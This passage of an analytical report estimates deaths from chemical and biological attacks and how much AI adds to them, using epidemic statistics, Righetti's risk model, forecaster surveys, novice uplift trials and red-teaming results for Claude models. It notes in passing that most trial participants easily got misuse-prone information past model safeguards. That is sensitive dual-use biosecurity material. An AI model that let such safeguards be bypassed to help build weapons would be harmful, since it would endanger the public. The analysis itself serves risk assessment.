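*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* applies the same exponent to deaths from biological attacks, using a method it calls naive, and calculates a probability of 0.000014 that an attack kills more than 5 billion people. With a minimum of one death and a maximum of 8 billion, this curve would give a mean of about 179,000 deaths per attack. The curve assumes that every attack kills someone, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the paper's tally did. The exponent is also poor evidence about how many people a biological attack would kill, because it is based mainly on injuries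 from a chemical attack.

### What the epidemic data show

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 deaths and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths, accounts for nearly two fifths of that mean. Their data end in April 2020 and include only 133,500 COVID-19 deaths. Using the 3.5 million deaths recorded by mid-2021 would raise the mean by 1%.

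For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb's fit implies that *a* is 0.62, so the mean appears infinite. But a death toll cannot exceed the world's population, so they stretched the scale to make a toll equal to the whole population infinite while hardly changing smaller tolls. They fitted the power law on the stretched scale and converted the result back. The corrected mean for all 72 epidemics is 7 million deaths, compared with 4.9 million in the raw data.

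Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether errors in historical records could explain the result. They changed every toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, and removed up to seven epidemics in another 10,000 copies. The exponent stayed in the range with no finite mean. But these tests cannot make up for the small number of large epidemics, since only 25 were above the threshold. They acknowledge that the standard error is large enough for the true exponent to be above 1.

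Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits the same epidemics. Data simulated from this distribution reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. Corral also found that *a* rises with the minimum size, as it would if the data were log-normal. A power law described the 21 largest epidemics adequately, but the log-normal fitted significantly better once smaller ones were included.

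Corral's fitted values imply a finite but very large mean of about 25 million deaths. More than half of that mean comes from epidemics that kill more people than are alive. Limiting the toll to 8 billion lowers the mean to about 14 million, twice Cirillo and Taleb's corrected figure. The calculation of expected deaths depends less on whether the mean is infinite in theory than on the shape of each curve between the Black Death's toll and the limit, where there are no data.

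A larger dataset gives a similar exponent, but for the intensity of epidemics rather than their total deaths. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls. It defines intensity as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's length in years, and reports a fitted exponent of *a* = 0.71. This exponent cannot be used for total deaths without information about duration. At today's population, an epidemic with an intensity of one death per thousand people per year would kill about 8 million people if it lasted one year and 16 million if it lasted two.

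| Fit | Events | Measure of harm | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard | Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | Deaths, from 10 upwards | 1.4 |
| Clauset and colleagues | 19 chemical and biological attacks | Deaths plus injuries | 0.5 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | Deaths, above about 200,000 | 0.62 |
| Corral, power-law version | The same 72 epidemics | Deaths, above about 33,000 | 0.34 |
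| Marani and colleagues | 395 epidemics, 1600–1945 | Deaths per world population per year | 0.71 |

### How far the epidemic record applies to attacks

The population limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the limit. The next table shows this for imaginary epidemics that each kill at least 10,000 people:

| *a* | Median deaths | Mean, limit of 800 million | Mean, limit of 8 billion |
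|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 16,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 0.7 | 27,000 | 960,000 | 1.9 million |
| 0.6 | 32,000 | 2.3 million | 5.7 million |

When the exponent *a* is 1.4, the upper limit on epidemic size hardly affects the mean. When *a* is 0.7, reducing the limit to a tenth halves the mean, and lowering *a* to 0.6 triples the mean under the higher limit. The data are not enough to estimate *a* to within 0.1, so an estimate of the average epidemic's size is uncertain by at least a factor of three. Whether an attack would resemble a natural epidemic is a further uncertainty.

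A deliberate epidemic could be worse than a natural one. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that evolution often trades a pathogen's deadliness against its ability to spread, which disfavors the most lethal natural diseases. Biotechnology might allow people to avoid that trade-off. If so, an estimate based on even a perfect record of natural epidemics would understate the harm from an engineered one.

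Other differences suggest less harm. The historical lists contain only outbreaks that grew large enough for someone to record them, while many attacks would fail. Most of the epidemics also happened before modern medicine. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics that vaccines or treatments ended, in order to study how diseases spread without medical intervention. They cite modelling in which COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries without restrictions and other measures.

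An analyst can account for failed attacks by estimating the chance of starting an epidemic separately and using the historical record only for the size of epidemics that have started. Medicine and engineering are harder to allow for because they change the size itself, with medicine reducing it and engineering increasing it. The record of natural epidemics is still a useful check, since it shows that epidemics can kill millions without any engineering and that the average size can be dozens of times the median. But analysts cannot use it to derive a precise exponent for attacks that have never happened.

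### Counting injuries, illness and money

Counting injuries as well as deaths makes chemical attacks look worse relative to past biological attacks, none of which started an epidemic. In the figures from Tin and colleagues, the average chemical event caused 15 times as many deaths as the average biological event and 36 times as many injuries. If ten injuries count as much as one death, the average chemical event caused 20 times as much harm.

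Epidemics also leave many survivors, so the result depends on what counts as an injury. A disease that kills 1% of the people it infects would leave 99 survivors per death, compared with about 8 injuries per death in the chemical data. If every survivor counts as injured, including injuries as well as deaths would multiply the number of people harmed by 100 for the epidemic and by about 9 for chemical attacks, making the epidemic's relative harm about eleven times as large.

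The comparison changes if we count only lasting illness. Suppose that 5% of the epidemic's survivors stay ill and each counts as a tenth of a death. The epidemic's total then rises by about half. Counting each chemical injury as a tenth of a death raises the chemical total by 78%, so this method slightly increases the harm of chemical attacks relative to the epidemic. Even that overstates the chemical harm, because it treats every recorded injury as serious. Castro-Delgado and colleagues note that some attacks have had effects thirty years later, but a count of injuries does not separate lasting harm from minor injuries.

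Money can be a different measure of harm or just another way to express deaths. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. Applying the same value to each death from a chemical attack would leave the comparison between chemical and biological attacks unchanged.

The economic loss per death varies between attacks. The anthrax letters killed five people, but thirteen years later the US federal biodefence budget was nearly eleven times its size at the time of the attacks, according to Tin and colleagues. Larger attacks may also cost more per death. Clauset and colleagues note that US share prices fell dramatically after the attacks of September 2001, while London's recovered the day after the bombings of July 2005, once it was clear that the attack was less severe than feared. If losses grow faster than deaths, measuring harm in money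 gives more weight to the largest events, so epidemics count for more in the comparison.

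## Estimating what AI adds to biological attacks

Terrorists have never caused an epidemic, so analysts estimate how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them would try, and how much a capable AI system would raise each number. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) described the existing studies as nascent and often speculative. Researchers have since produced a full numerical estimate, surveys of experts and controlled trials with novices. The forecasts suggest that AI could multiply the risk several times over, but the trials leave it unclear whether AI has raised the risk yet.

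### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti's estimate covers attacks by individuals or very small groups who make a virus themselves. It is the product of six numbers:

expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

- *A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment.
- *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
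- *O* is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as detection by the police.
- *R* is the share who would try in a given year.
- *E* is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.
- *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

The first four numbers differ between three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else with enough money.

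The AI-aided version assumes that AI has reached a set level of skill in both laboratory work and attack planning. A randomised trial would have to find that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. Science graduates using AI would also have to write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

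| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (*L*), baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles (*O*) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (*R*), baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, per million, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
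| Attacks per 1,000 years, baseline | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years, with AI | 11.7 | 34.3 | 10.4 |

The last two rows come from multiplying the others. Among biology PhDs at baseline, 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.65 leaves 19,500 people who could carry out an attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, they would carry out about 5.9 attacks in 1,000 years. Across all three groups, the total is about 8 attacks in 1,000 years at baseline and 56 with AI.

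Righetti puts the chance that an attack causes an epidemic at about 20%, with or without AI. This estimate multiplies a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, so 20% is a generous rounding. At 20%, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with AI, close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%.

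The summary describes *O* as the share of people whom the police or other obstacles would stop, but the detailed tables use nearly the same figures as the share who would succeed. Only the second reading reproduces the result, since the first would put the yearly chance with AI above 2%.

### Where the added risk comes from

At baseline, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the expected attacks, even though science graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to one. With AI, science graduates account for about 60% of them. Most of the added risk therefore comes from people who could not make a virus today, so the estimate depends heavily on how much AI helps beginners.

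The estimate also depends on how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti doubles the share of science graduates and others who would try, reasoning that a better chance of success would attract more people. Without that doubling, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the added risk therefore comes from an assumption about motives, which laboratory trials cannot test.

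The two effects multiply each other. In Righetti's simulations, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one attempt per million people. If both rise, the median exceeds 100,000.

The table shows no effect from better planning because *O* stays the same. Righetti assumes that AI would help people plan but would also bring in less able attackers, who are more likely to make mistakes, and that these effects roughly cancel. This is also a judgment, and if AI instead doubled *O* for science graduates and others, the number of attacks from those groups would double.

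### Medians and means

The published death tolls are lower than the last two steps of the calculation imply. Multiplying a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year, but the published figure is 14,000. At baseline, the same multiplication gives 3,750, but the published figure is 2,000.

The published tolls are medians from a simulation. Righetti gave each of the six numbers a range, drew values at random from the ranges 100,000 times, and calculated the yearly deaths for each draw. The median for the AI-aided version was 14,000. But the figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is close to a mean. If deaths follow a log-normal distribution with 90% of outcomes between 100,000 and 10 million, the median is 1 million and the mean is 2.7 million. Multiplying a median chance by a mean toll gives neither the median nor the mean of yearly deaths.

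The mean is the right figure for expected harm. Suppose the true average is equally likely to be 200, 2,000 or 20,000 deaths a year. The median is 2,000, but the mean is 7,400, and anyone who must act before learning which value is right should plan for 7,400.

The published ranges allow a rough estimate of the means. If yearly deaths follow a log-normal distribution, then

mean = median × e^(*σ*²/2), where *σ* = ln(upper end ÷ lower end)/3.29

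and the two ends are those of the 90% range. At baseline, the range from 146 to 35,000 gives a *σ* of 1.67 and a mean about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. With AI, the range from 1,200 to 305,000 gives a mean of about 58,000. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, four times the 12,000 that comes from subtracting one median from the other.

The mean is larger than the median but also less robust, because under the same log-normal assumption the worst 5% of the simulated results account for about half of it. Those results require nearly every input to be near its upper end, and someone who finds that far-fetched could reasonably choose a much lower figure. That choice would hardly change the ratio between the two versions, since AI multiplies both the median and the mean by about seven.

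### What the estimate leaves out

Righetti describes the result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI, because it covers only one kind of attacker and one kind of weapon, leaving out states, larger terrorist groups and anthrax. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, which is comparable to the death toll of an epidemic. Righetti considers such an attack plausible only for groups with more resources, which may need less help from AI.

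Smaller attacks with agents that do not spread would add little. Reaching 1,000 expected deaths a year would require more than ten such attacks annually, each killing more than 100 people, which is far beyond anything in the record of biological terrorism.

The range for deaths per epidemic runs from about the toll of an Ebola outbreak to slightly below that of COVID-19. It is based on three studies. One, on influenza, implies an average of about 20 million deaths per event. Most of the averages implied by the other two fall between 1 million and 4.5 million, or between 400,000 and 1.1 million if epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded. Using the corrected mean of 7 million that Cirillo and Taleb calculated for historical epidemics would nearly triple the expected deaths.

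In a further scenario, AI systems can also help find new viruses with epidemic potential. Righetti raises the chance that an attack causes an epidemic to 30% and the average toll to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but the median yearly toll rises to about 52,000, with a 90% range from 4,000 to 985,000, mostly because epidemics are larger.

All these figures also rest on the assumption that nobody adds safeguards in response. That suits their purpose of showing how much safeguards would be worth, but it makes them poor forecasts.

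### What other forecasters think

Six experts and five superforecasters (generalists with strong records of accurate prediction) reviewed Righetti's estimate and gave their own. Their median yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI, and their median toll rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. The ranges for the toll were wider than Righetti's, from 100 to 68,000 deaths at baseline and from 550 to 250,000 with AI. The rough conversion from medians to means gives about 31,000 added deaths a year, which is closer to Righetti's 50,000 than the difference between the medians is.

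This agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and numbers before answering, which probably drew their answers towards those numbers. Their group medians also fit together poorly. The experts' median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median death toll rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen when the median for each question comes from a different person. Several reviewers also declined to assume that AI would make more people attempt attacks, and one called the idea too speculative.

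A larger survey avoided the problem of showing people an answer first. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

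These percentages resemble Righetti's, but the institute counted all human-caused epidemics, including those from laboratory accidents, and set the minimum death toll ten times higher. An expert could therefore accept the institute's 0.3% figure and still think lone attackers pose much less risk than Righetti estimates.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk, about 90% by their median estimates. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median expert put the yearly chance at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if companies kept their most advanced models private and protected them against misuse, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. These estimates assume all of those measures are in place, so the reduction cannot apply to AI systems that anyone can download and modify.

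### The dispute over hands-on skill

For beginners, the most important number is their chance of success in the laboratory, which is also the number experts disagree about most. Righetti collected estimates for science graduates without AI that ranged from about 0.02%, based on error rates in other technical work, to 5%, the upper figure from a panel of experts. The estimate of 1% lies between these figures, which differ by a factor of 250.

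Those who consider the work very hard point to tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. Experiments often fail for reasons that written instructions don't mention, and new students can need months to learn a procedure even under supervision. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, most beginners will still be unable to do the work even if a chatbot explains the science perfectly.

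Others think this obstacle is shrinking or was never so large. Many of the case studies that stress tacit knowledge date from the 1980s and 1990s, and techniques have since become simpler. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. Its main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry well enough to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024, which gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They conclude that AI can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

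The bomber's case shows that a determined amateur can master difficult practical work, but we cannot infer from one success how many people tried and failed. Accurate instructions are not enough evidence either, because the two sides disagree about whether a beginner could follow them. Testing whether beginners can requires an experiment in which they do the work.

### Trials with novices

Two trials have tested novices with AI systems from about mid-2025, and their results point in opposite directions. The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 people with little or no experience of biology experiments difficult problems to solve at a computer. Some had access to several leading AI models, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than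 experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The comparison between novices with and without AI is fairer, but participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they worked. The AI models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so people with more practice at using AI could have gained more. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse.

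In the second trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, with the necessary materials and minimal instructions, to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 6.6% of those with only the internet completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI. Some of the AI models had their biosecurity safeguards removed, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

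These percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. With numbers so small, the result is compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 7. The trial therefore cannot rule out that AI doubled the success rate. It is evidence against a gain of 10 points, the level that Righetti's AI-aided version assumes, at least for the AI systems and amount of time tested.

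Together, the trials suggest that AI in 2025 gave novices much of the knowledge they lacked but little of the practical skill, which supports those who stress tacit knowledge. However, two features of the laboratory trial limit how far this finding applies to real attackers.

One is persistence. In the experts' forecasts that Righetti used, a science graduate's chance of making a virus rises from 0.8% after three months of work to 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Few people would keep going for a year or more, but those who did would account for 63% of the successes. An eight-week trial with ordinary volunteers gives little information about them. It gives better evidence about the larger number who would give up early, and AI would have to help those people succeed quickly to raise the total risk by much.

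The tasks were also only part of the work. Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success at the tasks would be closely linked to the ability to make an influenza virus. But a person who completed all three would still face the practical obstacles that Righetti counts separately.

The results surprised most of the 77 forecasters, who included superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of beginners would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%. Because the virologists overestimated how well beginners would do, their opinions on how hard the hands-on work is for them deserve less weight than their experience suggests.

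After learning the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most made small changes or none. They said they would raise their estimates to a median of 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and to a median of 1.3% if the success rate was 50%.

These answers cast doubt on the earlier survey's figure of 1.5%, which was conditional on AI matching a group of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, yet the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still put the risk at 0.3%. The earlier experts had mostly expected AI to reach that level after 2030, so they may have imagined a world in which AI had also advanced in many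 other ways. Their forecast is better evidence of how they would judge the risk in such a world than of how much risk a high test score adds.

### Where AI systems stand now

Test scores have continued to rise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221. The best AI systems now score well above most specialists on written questions about laboratory work.

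A high score does not by itself show that AI has reached Righetti's laboratory threshold. AI systems were already matching top virologists on written tests when the Active Site trial found no measurable benefit. But the trial is weak evidence about today's systems, which are more than a year newer than those it tested. The forecasters expected 7% of novices to succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Forecasters have overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory and underestimated how soon it would match virologists on written tests.

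The table below uses Righetti's inputs to show how much the estimate of added deaths depends on the answer. The change gets larger with each row, and the added deaths are means under the log-normal assumption.

| What AI changes | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% | 0 |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 2% | 0.19% | 1,600 |
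| It rises to 11% instead | 0.47% | 16,000 |
| Laboratory success also rises for PhDs and others | 0.68% | 26,000 |
| More people also try | 1.1% | 49,000 |

The laboratory trial's results fit the first two rows best, but they do not rule out a gain of several percentage points. A reasonable range for the AI systems of late 2026 is from almost no added deaths to tens of thousands a year. A larger trial with current systems could narrow that range considerably, but it would not measure how many people would want to use them for an attack.

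## Estimating what AI adds to chemical attacks

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the deaths that AI-aided chemical attacks would cause. The closest work is Righetti's model of biological attacks. A chemical version can use the same structure, and it has the advantage that enough chemical attacks have happened for an analyst to check the result against them.

### Five inputs

The chemical version is a product of five inputs:

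expected deaths per year = *N* × *T* × (1 − *S*) × *P* × *D*

- *N* is the number of people able to attempt a chemical attack.
- *T* is the share of them who set out to do so in a given year.
- *S* is the share of those people whom the police, suppliers or others stop beforehand.
- *P* is the share of the remaining attempts that succeed, meaning that they injure or kill someone.
- *D* is the average number of deaths per success.

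The first three inputs multiply to give the number of attacks and attempts a year, and the other two multiply to give the average deaths in each. In the record, these products are roughly seven attacks a year and four deaths per attack, so the baseline is about 28 deaths a year. The individual inputs are much less certain. For example, if twice as many people were able to attack but half as large a share tried, there would still be seven attacks a year.

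To estimate what AI adds, an analyst needs only the baseline total and the proportional change in each factor, because multiplying them together gives the new total. Suppose AI raised *N*, *T*, (1 − *S*), *P* and *D* by 20% each. The total would be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times the baseline, rising from 28 deaths a year to about 70. Several small effects can therefore combine into a large one, even if no single test would detect any of them.

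The share of plots that reach an attempt and the share of attempts that succeed cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much harm AI can add by raising either one. About half of the chemical events in the CBRN Event Database were plots that never reached an attempt. Even if the authorities had stopped all of those plots, and AI had enabled every one to go ahead, the number of attempts would only have doubled. If two in five attempts already hurt someone, making every attempt succeed would multiply the harm by 2.5 at most. The number of capable people, the share who try and the deaths per success have more room to grow.

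| Input | What AI could change | What AI leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| People able (*N*) | Explains science that used to take years of study | Access to materials and equipment, practical skill |
| Share who try (*T*) | Makes an attack seem more achievable | Motive, and the appeal of simpler weapons |
| Share stopped (*S*) | Reduces the need to ask other people for help, but creates records that a company can check | Controls on purchases, informants, police work |
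| Share who succeed (*P*) | Corrects mistakes in a plan, or introduces new ones | Lack of practice, and chance |
| Deaths per success (*D*) | Steers an attacker towards a more harmful plan | A chemical's inability to multiply, emergency care |

A single figure for *N* would combine attacks that require very different levels of skill. Many people could already misuse a common toxic chemical, so AI can add few more. Far fewer could make a nerve agent, and AI might increase that number by a larger proportion if lack of knowledge is what stops most people. It is better to run the calculation separately for simple and advanced attacks and add the results, as Righetti did for groups with different levels of education.

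The share who try must be adjusted because some of the extra chemical attackers would otherwise have used a gun or a bomb, a problem the biological model could mostly ignore. The Global Terrorism Database lists about 3,400 terrorist incidents a year from 1970 to 2015, of which about six a year were chemical. If AI led one in a thousand of the other attackers to switch to chemicals, there would be three or four more chemical attacks a year, an increase of about half. But the estimate must subtract the deaths that the guns and bombs would have caused. Because most chemical attacks kill nobody, the switch could reduce total deaths.

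### More attacks or worse attacks

Suppose there are ten attacks a year and each kills one person. Doubling the number of attacks adds 10 deaths a year. Raising the average death toll per attack to 20, with the number of attacks unchanged, adds 190.

The two effects also multiply each other. Twenty attacks that kill 20 people each would cause 400 deaths a year, 390 more than at the start. The separate effects, 10 and 190, add up to 200. The other 190 come from the ten new attacks also being deadlier.

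The comparison is uneven because it sets a doubling against a twentyfold rise. The same proportional increase in either the number of attacks or their average severity would add the same number of deaths, so severity matters more only if it could plausibly change by more. A twentyfold rise in the number of chemical attacks would require many more people to want to carry one out, and it isn't obvious how AI would cause that. Severity already varies enormously between attacks, so a change in the mix of attacks could change the average a lot.

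An invented example shows how. Each year there are ten simple attacks that kill one person each, and a 10% chance of an advanced attack that kills 100, so each kind causes 10 expected deaths a year. AI then raises the frequency of advanced attacks from 0.1 to 0.4 a year and changes nothing else:

| | Attacks per year | Average deaths per attack | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
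| After | 10.4 | 4.8 | 50 |

The number of attacks has risen by only 3%, but expected deaths have risen by 150%. The 3% rise would not be noticeable in the yearly count, and even someone looking specifically for advanced attacks would have about a 45% chance of seeing none in the first two years. A steady count of chemical attacks is therefore poor evidence that AI has added little harm.

### Planning, materials and practical skill

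Whether AI can bring about advanced attacks depends on what has prevented them so far. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a 15-member working group of scientists and industry experts, lists obstacles to illicitly producing highly toxic chemicals: the need for tacit knowledge and for access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains.

The working group concludes that AI tools can make it easier and quicker to plan how to produce a chemical. In the five-input frame, this would mainly raise the number of people able to attempt an attack. But people who lack the materials or equipment would be no closer to an attack. How much planning help matters therefore depends on how many would-be attackers already have everything else they need, and the working group's report gives no figure for that.

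Automation could eventually reduce the need for practical skill as well. The report describes "cloud laboratories", where robots carry out experiments for remote customers, and "self-driving laboratories", where AI also chooses the next experiment. It cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering cloud laboratories. If customers no longer do the work by hand, the authorities would learn only part of what they are doing from checks on purchases of chemicals and equipment.

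However, an attacker who used such a service would have to submit the work to a company that can verify customers, screen orders and keep records. The share of attempts stopped could then rise instead of falling. This depends on how carefully providers check, which is one reason the working group wants the OPCW to monitor them. The group also cites a review concluding that the security concerns are manageable if providers act early and keep people accountable. Self-driving laboratories are still mostly in advanced research settings, so for now they probably add little to the risk from individuals or small groups.

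The report also describes a widely cited study in which a commercial drug-discovery model generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic. This striking demonstration is weak evidence about deaths, because predicting a molecule's toxicity is different from making it. Existing nerve agents are also already extremely toxic, so a lack of sufficiently poisonous molecules is not what has kept the death tolls of past attacks down.

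The working group drew on published research and 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts. Its chapter on synthesis and automation is good evidence about which obstacles AI affects, but it does not estimate how many attacks AI would cause or how many people they would kill, so an analyst cannot use it to calculate how much AI multiplies the expected harm.

*The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025), an opinion article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes the stronger claim that AI design tools are making nerve-agent attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable" by weakening the tight controls on ingredients. Police have uncovered more than a dozen plots to make ricin, but Jogalekar knows of no publicly documented attempt by an amateur to make a nerve agent. Jogalekar attributes the absence of such attempts to these controls rather than to a shortage of people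 who know chemistry.

If Jogalekar is right that amateurs lack access rather than knowledge, ordinary chatbot explanations of chemistry would add little, and the argument rests entirely on AI's effect on access. On that point, the article describes what software can propose but gives no case of someone without training turning a proposal into a working weapon. A proposal can fail in practice, and the OPCW's point about tacit knowledge applies to a new method at least as much as to an established one, because fewer people have experience with the new one.

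According to the article, easier design may not lead to mass-casualty attacks, but even a "small uptick" in successful attempts could disrupt a country's politics and give a government an excuse to suspend civil liberties. Death counts don't measure that kind of harm. A small rise in severe attacks could also substantially increase expected deaths. One extra attack every ten years as deadly as the worst chemical attack in the Global Terrorism Database, which killed 200 people, would add 20 expected deaths a year to a baseline of about 28.

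### What chemistry experts found

Red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, gives more direct evidence about what current systems can do. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts in chemistry and biology develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 to 4. Most worked with an earlier version that lacked the usual safeguards, so the scores reflect what the model could do rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

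A score of 0 means the model offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 3 means it helped about as much as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offered rare insights that few experts could provide. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert and about equal to its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The biology experts' median score was 2.

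The chemistry scores average 2, the same as the biology median, but that number doesn't match any of the three experts' opinions. The panel is too small to show what most chemistry experts would think. Even if only half of them would rate the model as highly as the two did, a random panel of three would include at least two who would do so half the time. The experts may also have disagreed because they worked on different scenarios or because some were better than others at getting help from a model.

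These scores are even harder to translate into the five inputs, because they record how useful the model seemed to experts. Anthropic reports that reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that turned out to be guesses, and plans that were too optimistic. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. A novice might therefore gain less than an expert's score suggests. But a novice could also learn from advice that an expert finds obvious.

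Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It calls this a conservative choice and acknowledges that it is hard to be sure the model has reached that level. Because the classification covers chemical and biological weapons together, it does not establish that the model could give such help with chemical ones. The card's five automated tests are all biological, covering virology, the screening of DNA orders, and the design of biological molecules. Apart from those three experts' ratings, the card contains little evidence specific to chemistry.

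Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had a similar imbalance, with about one page on chemical risk and about nine on biological risk. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that card, two experts in defence against chemical weapons found the model a useful "force multiplier" that did not offer novel insights. Both exercises suggest that AI can help someone who already knows the field, but neither measured how many more people could carry out an attack.

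Small panels matter more as automated tests become less informative. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the later card, argues that models keep reaching the top of the formal tests, so decisions about the most advanced capabilities rest largely on impressions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, falls short of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but wants the company to explain what result would cross it. An impression can be well founded when many experts share it, but the 5.1 card has only three experts on chemistry, and they disagree.

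### What knowledge benchmarks can show

Other developers and researchers do test chemistry automatically. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on these tests, finds that each one measures a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, its ability to reason about it or its refusal to discuss it. ChemSafetyBench, for example, has more than 30,000 prompts about the properties, legality and production of chemicals. Experts average 43.3% on the chemistry questions in another benchmark, WMDP, and one risk-management framework bases its chemical warning level on that score.

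A low score on a knowledge test suggests that a model would add little, because a model that gets the science wrong is unlikely to teach it well. A high score is harder to interpret, because some of the same facts may be in textbooks or on the internet, in which case the model's answers add little to what people can already find. Beating the expert average also doesn't show that a beginner could act on the answers. In the Active Site trial on biology, novices with AI did no better than those without it.

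Refusal tests measure how much of a model's knowledge reaches a user who asks for it. An analyst needs both refusal results and knowledge scores, because a model that refuses no dangerous requests may know little, and a knowledge score alone would overstate the help available from a model that refuses nearly all of them. Neither test measures motive, access to materials or the number of people an attack would harm.

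An analyst would learn more from a trial in which beginners carried out harmless chemical tasks with and without AI. The trial could give a range for how much AI changes the number of people able to do the practical work, much as the Active Site trial did for biology. It would not show how many of those people would want to attack anyone.

### Misuse that a company has observed

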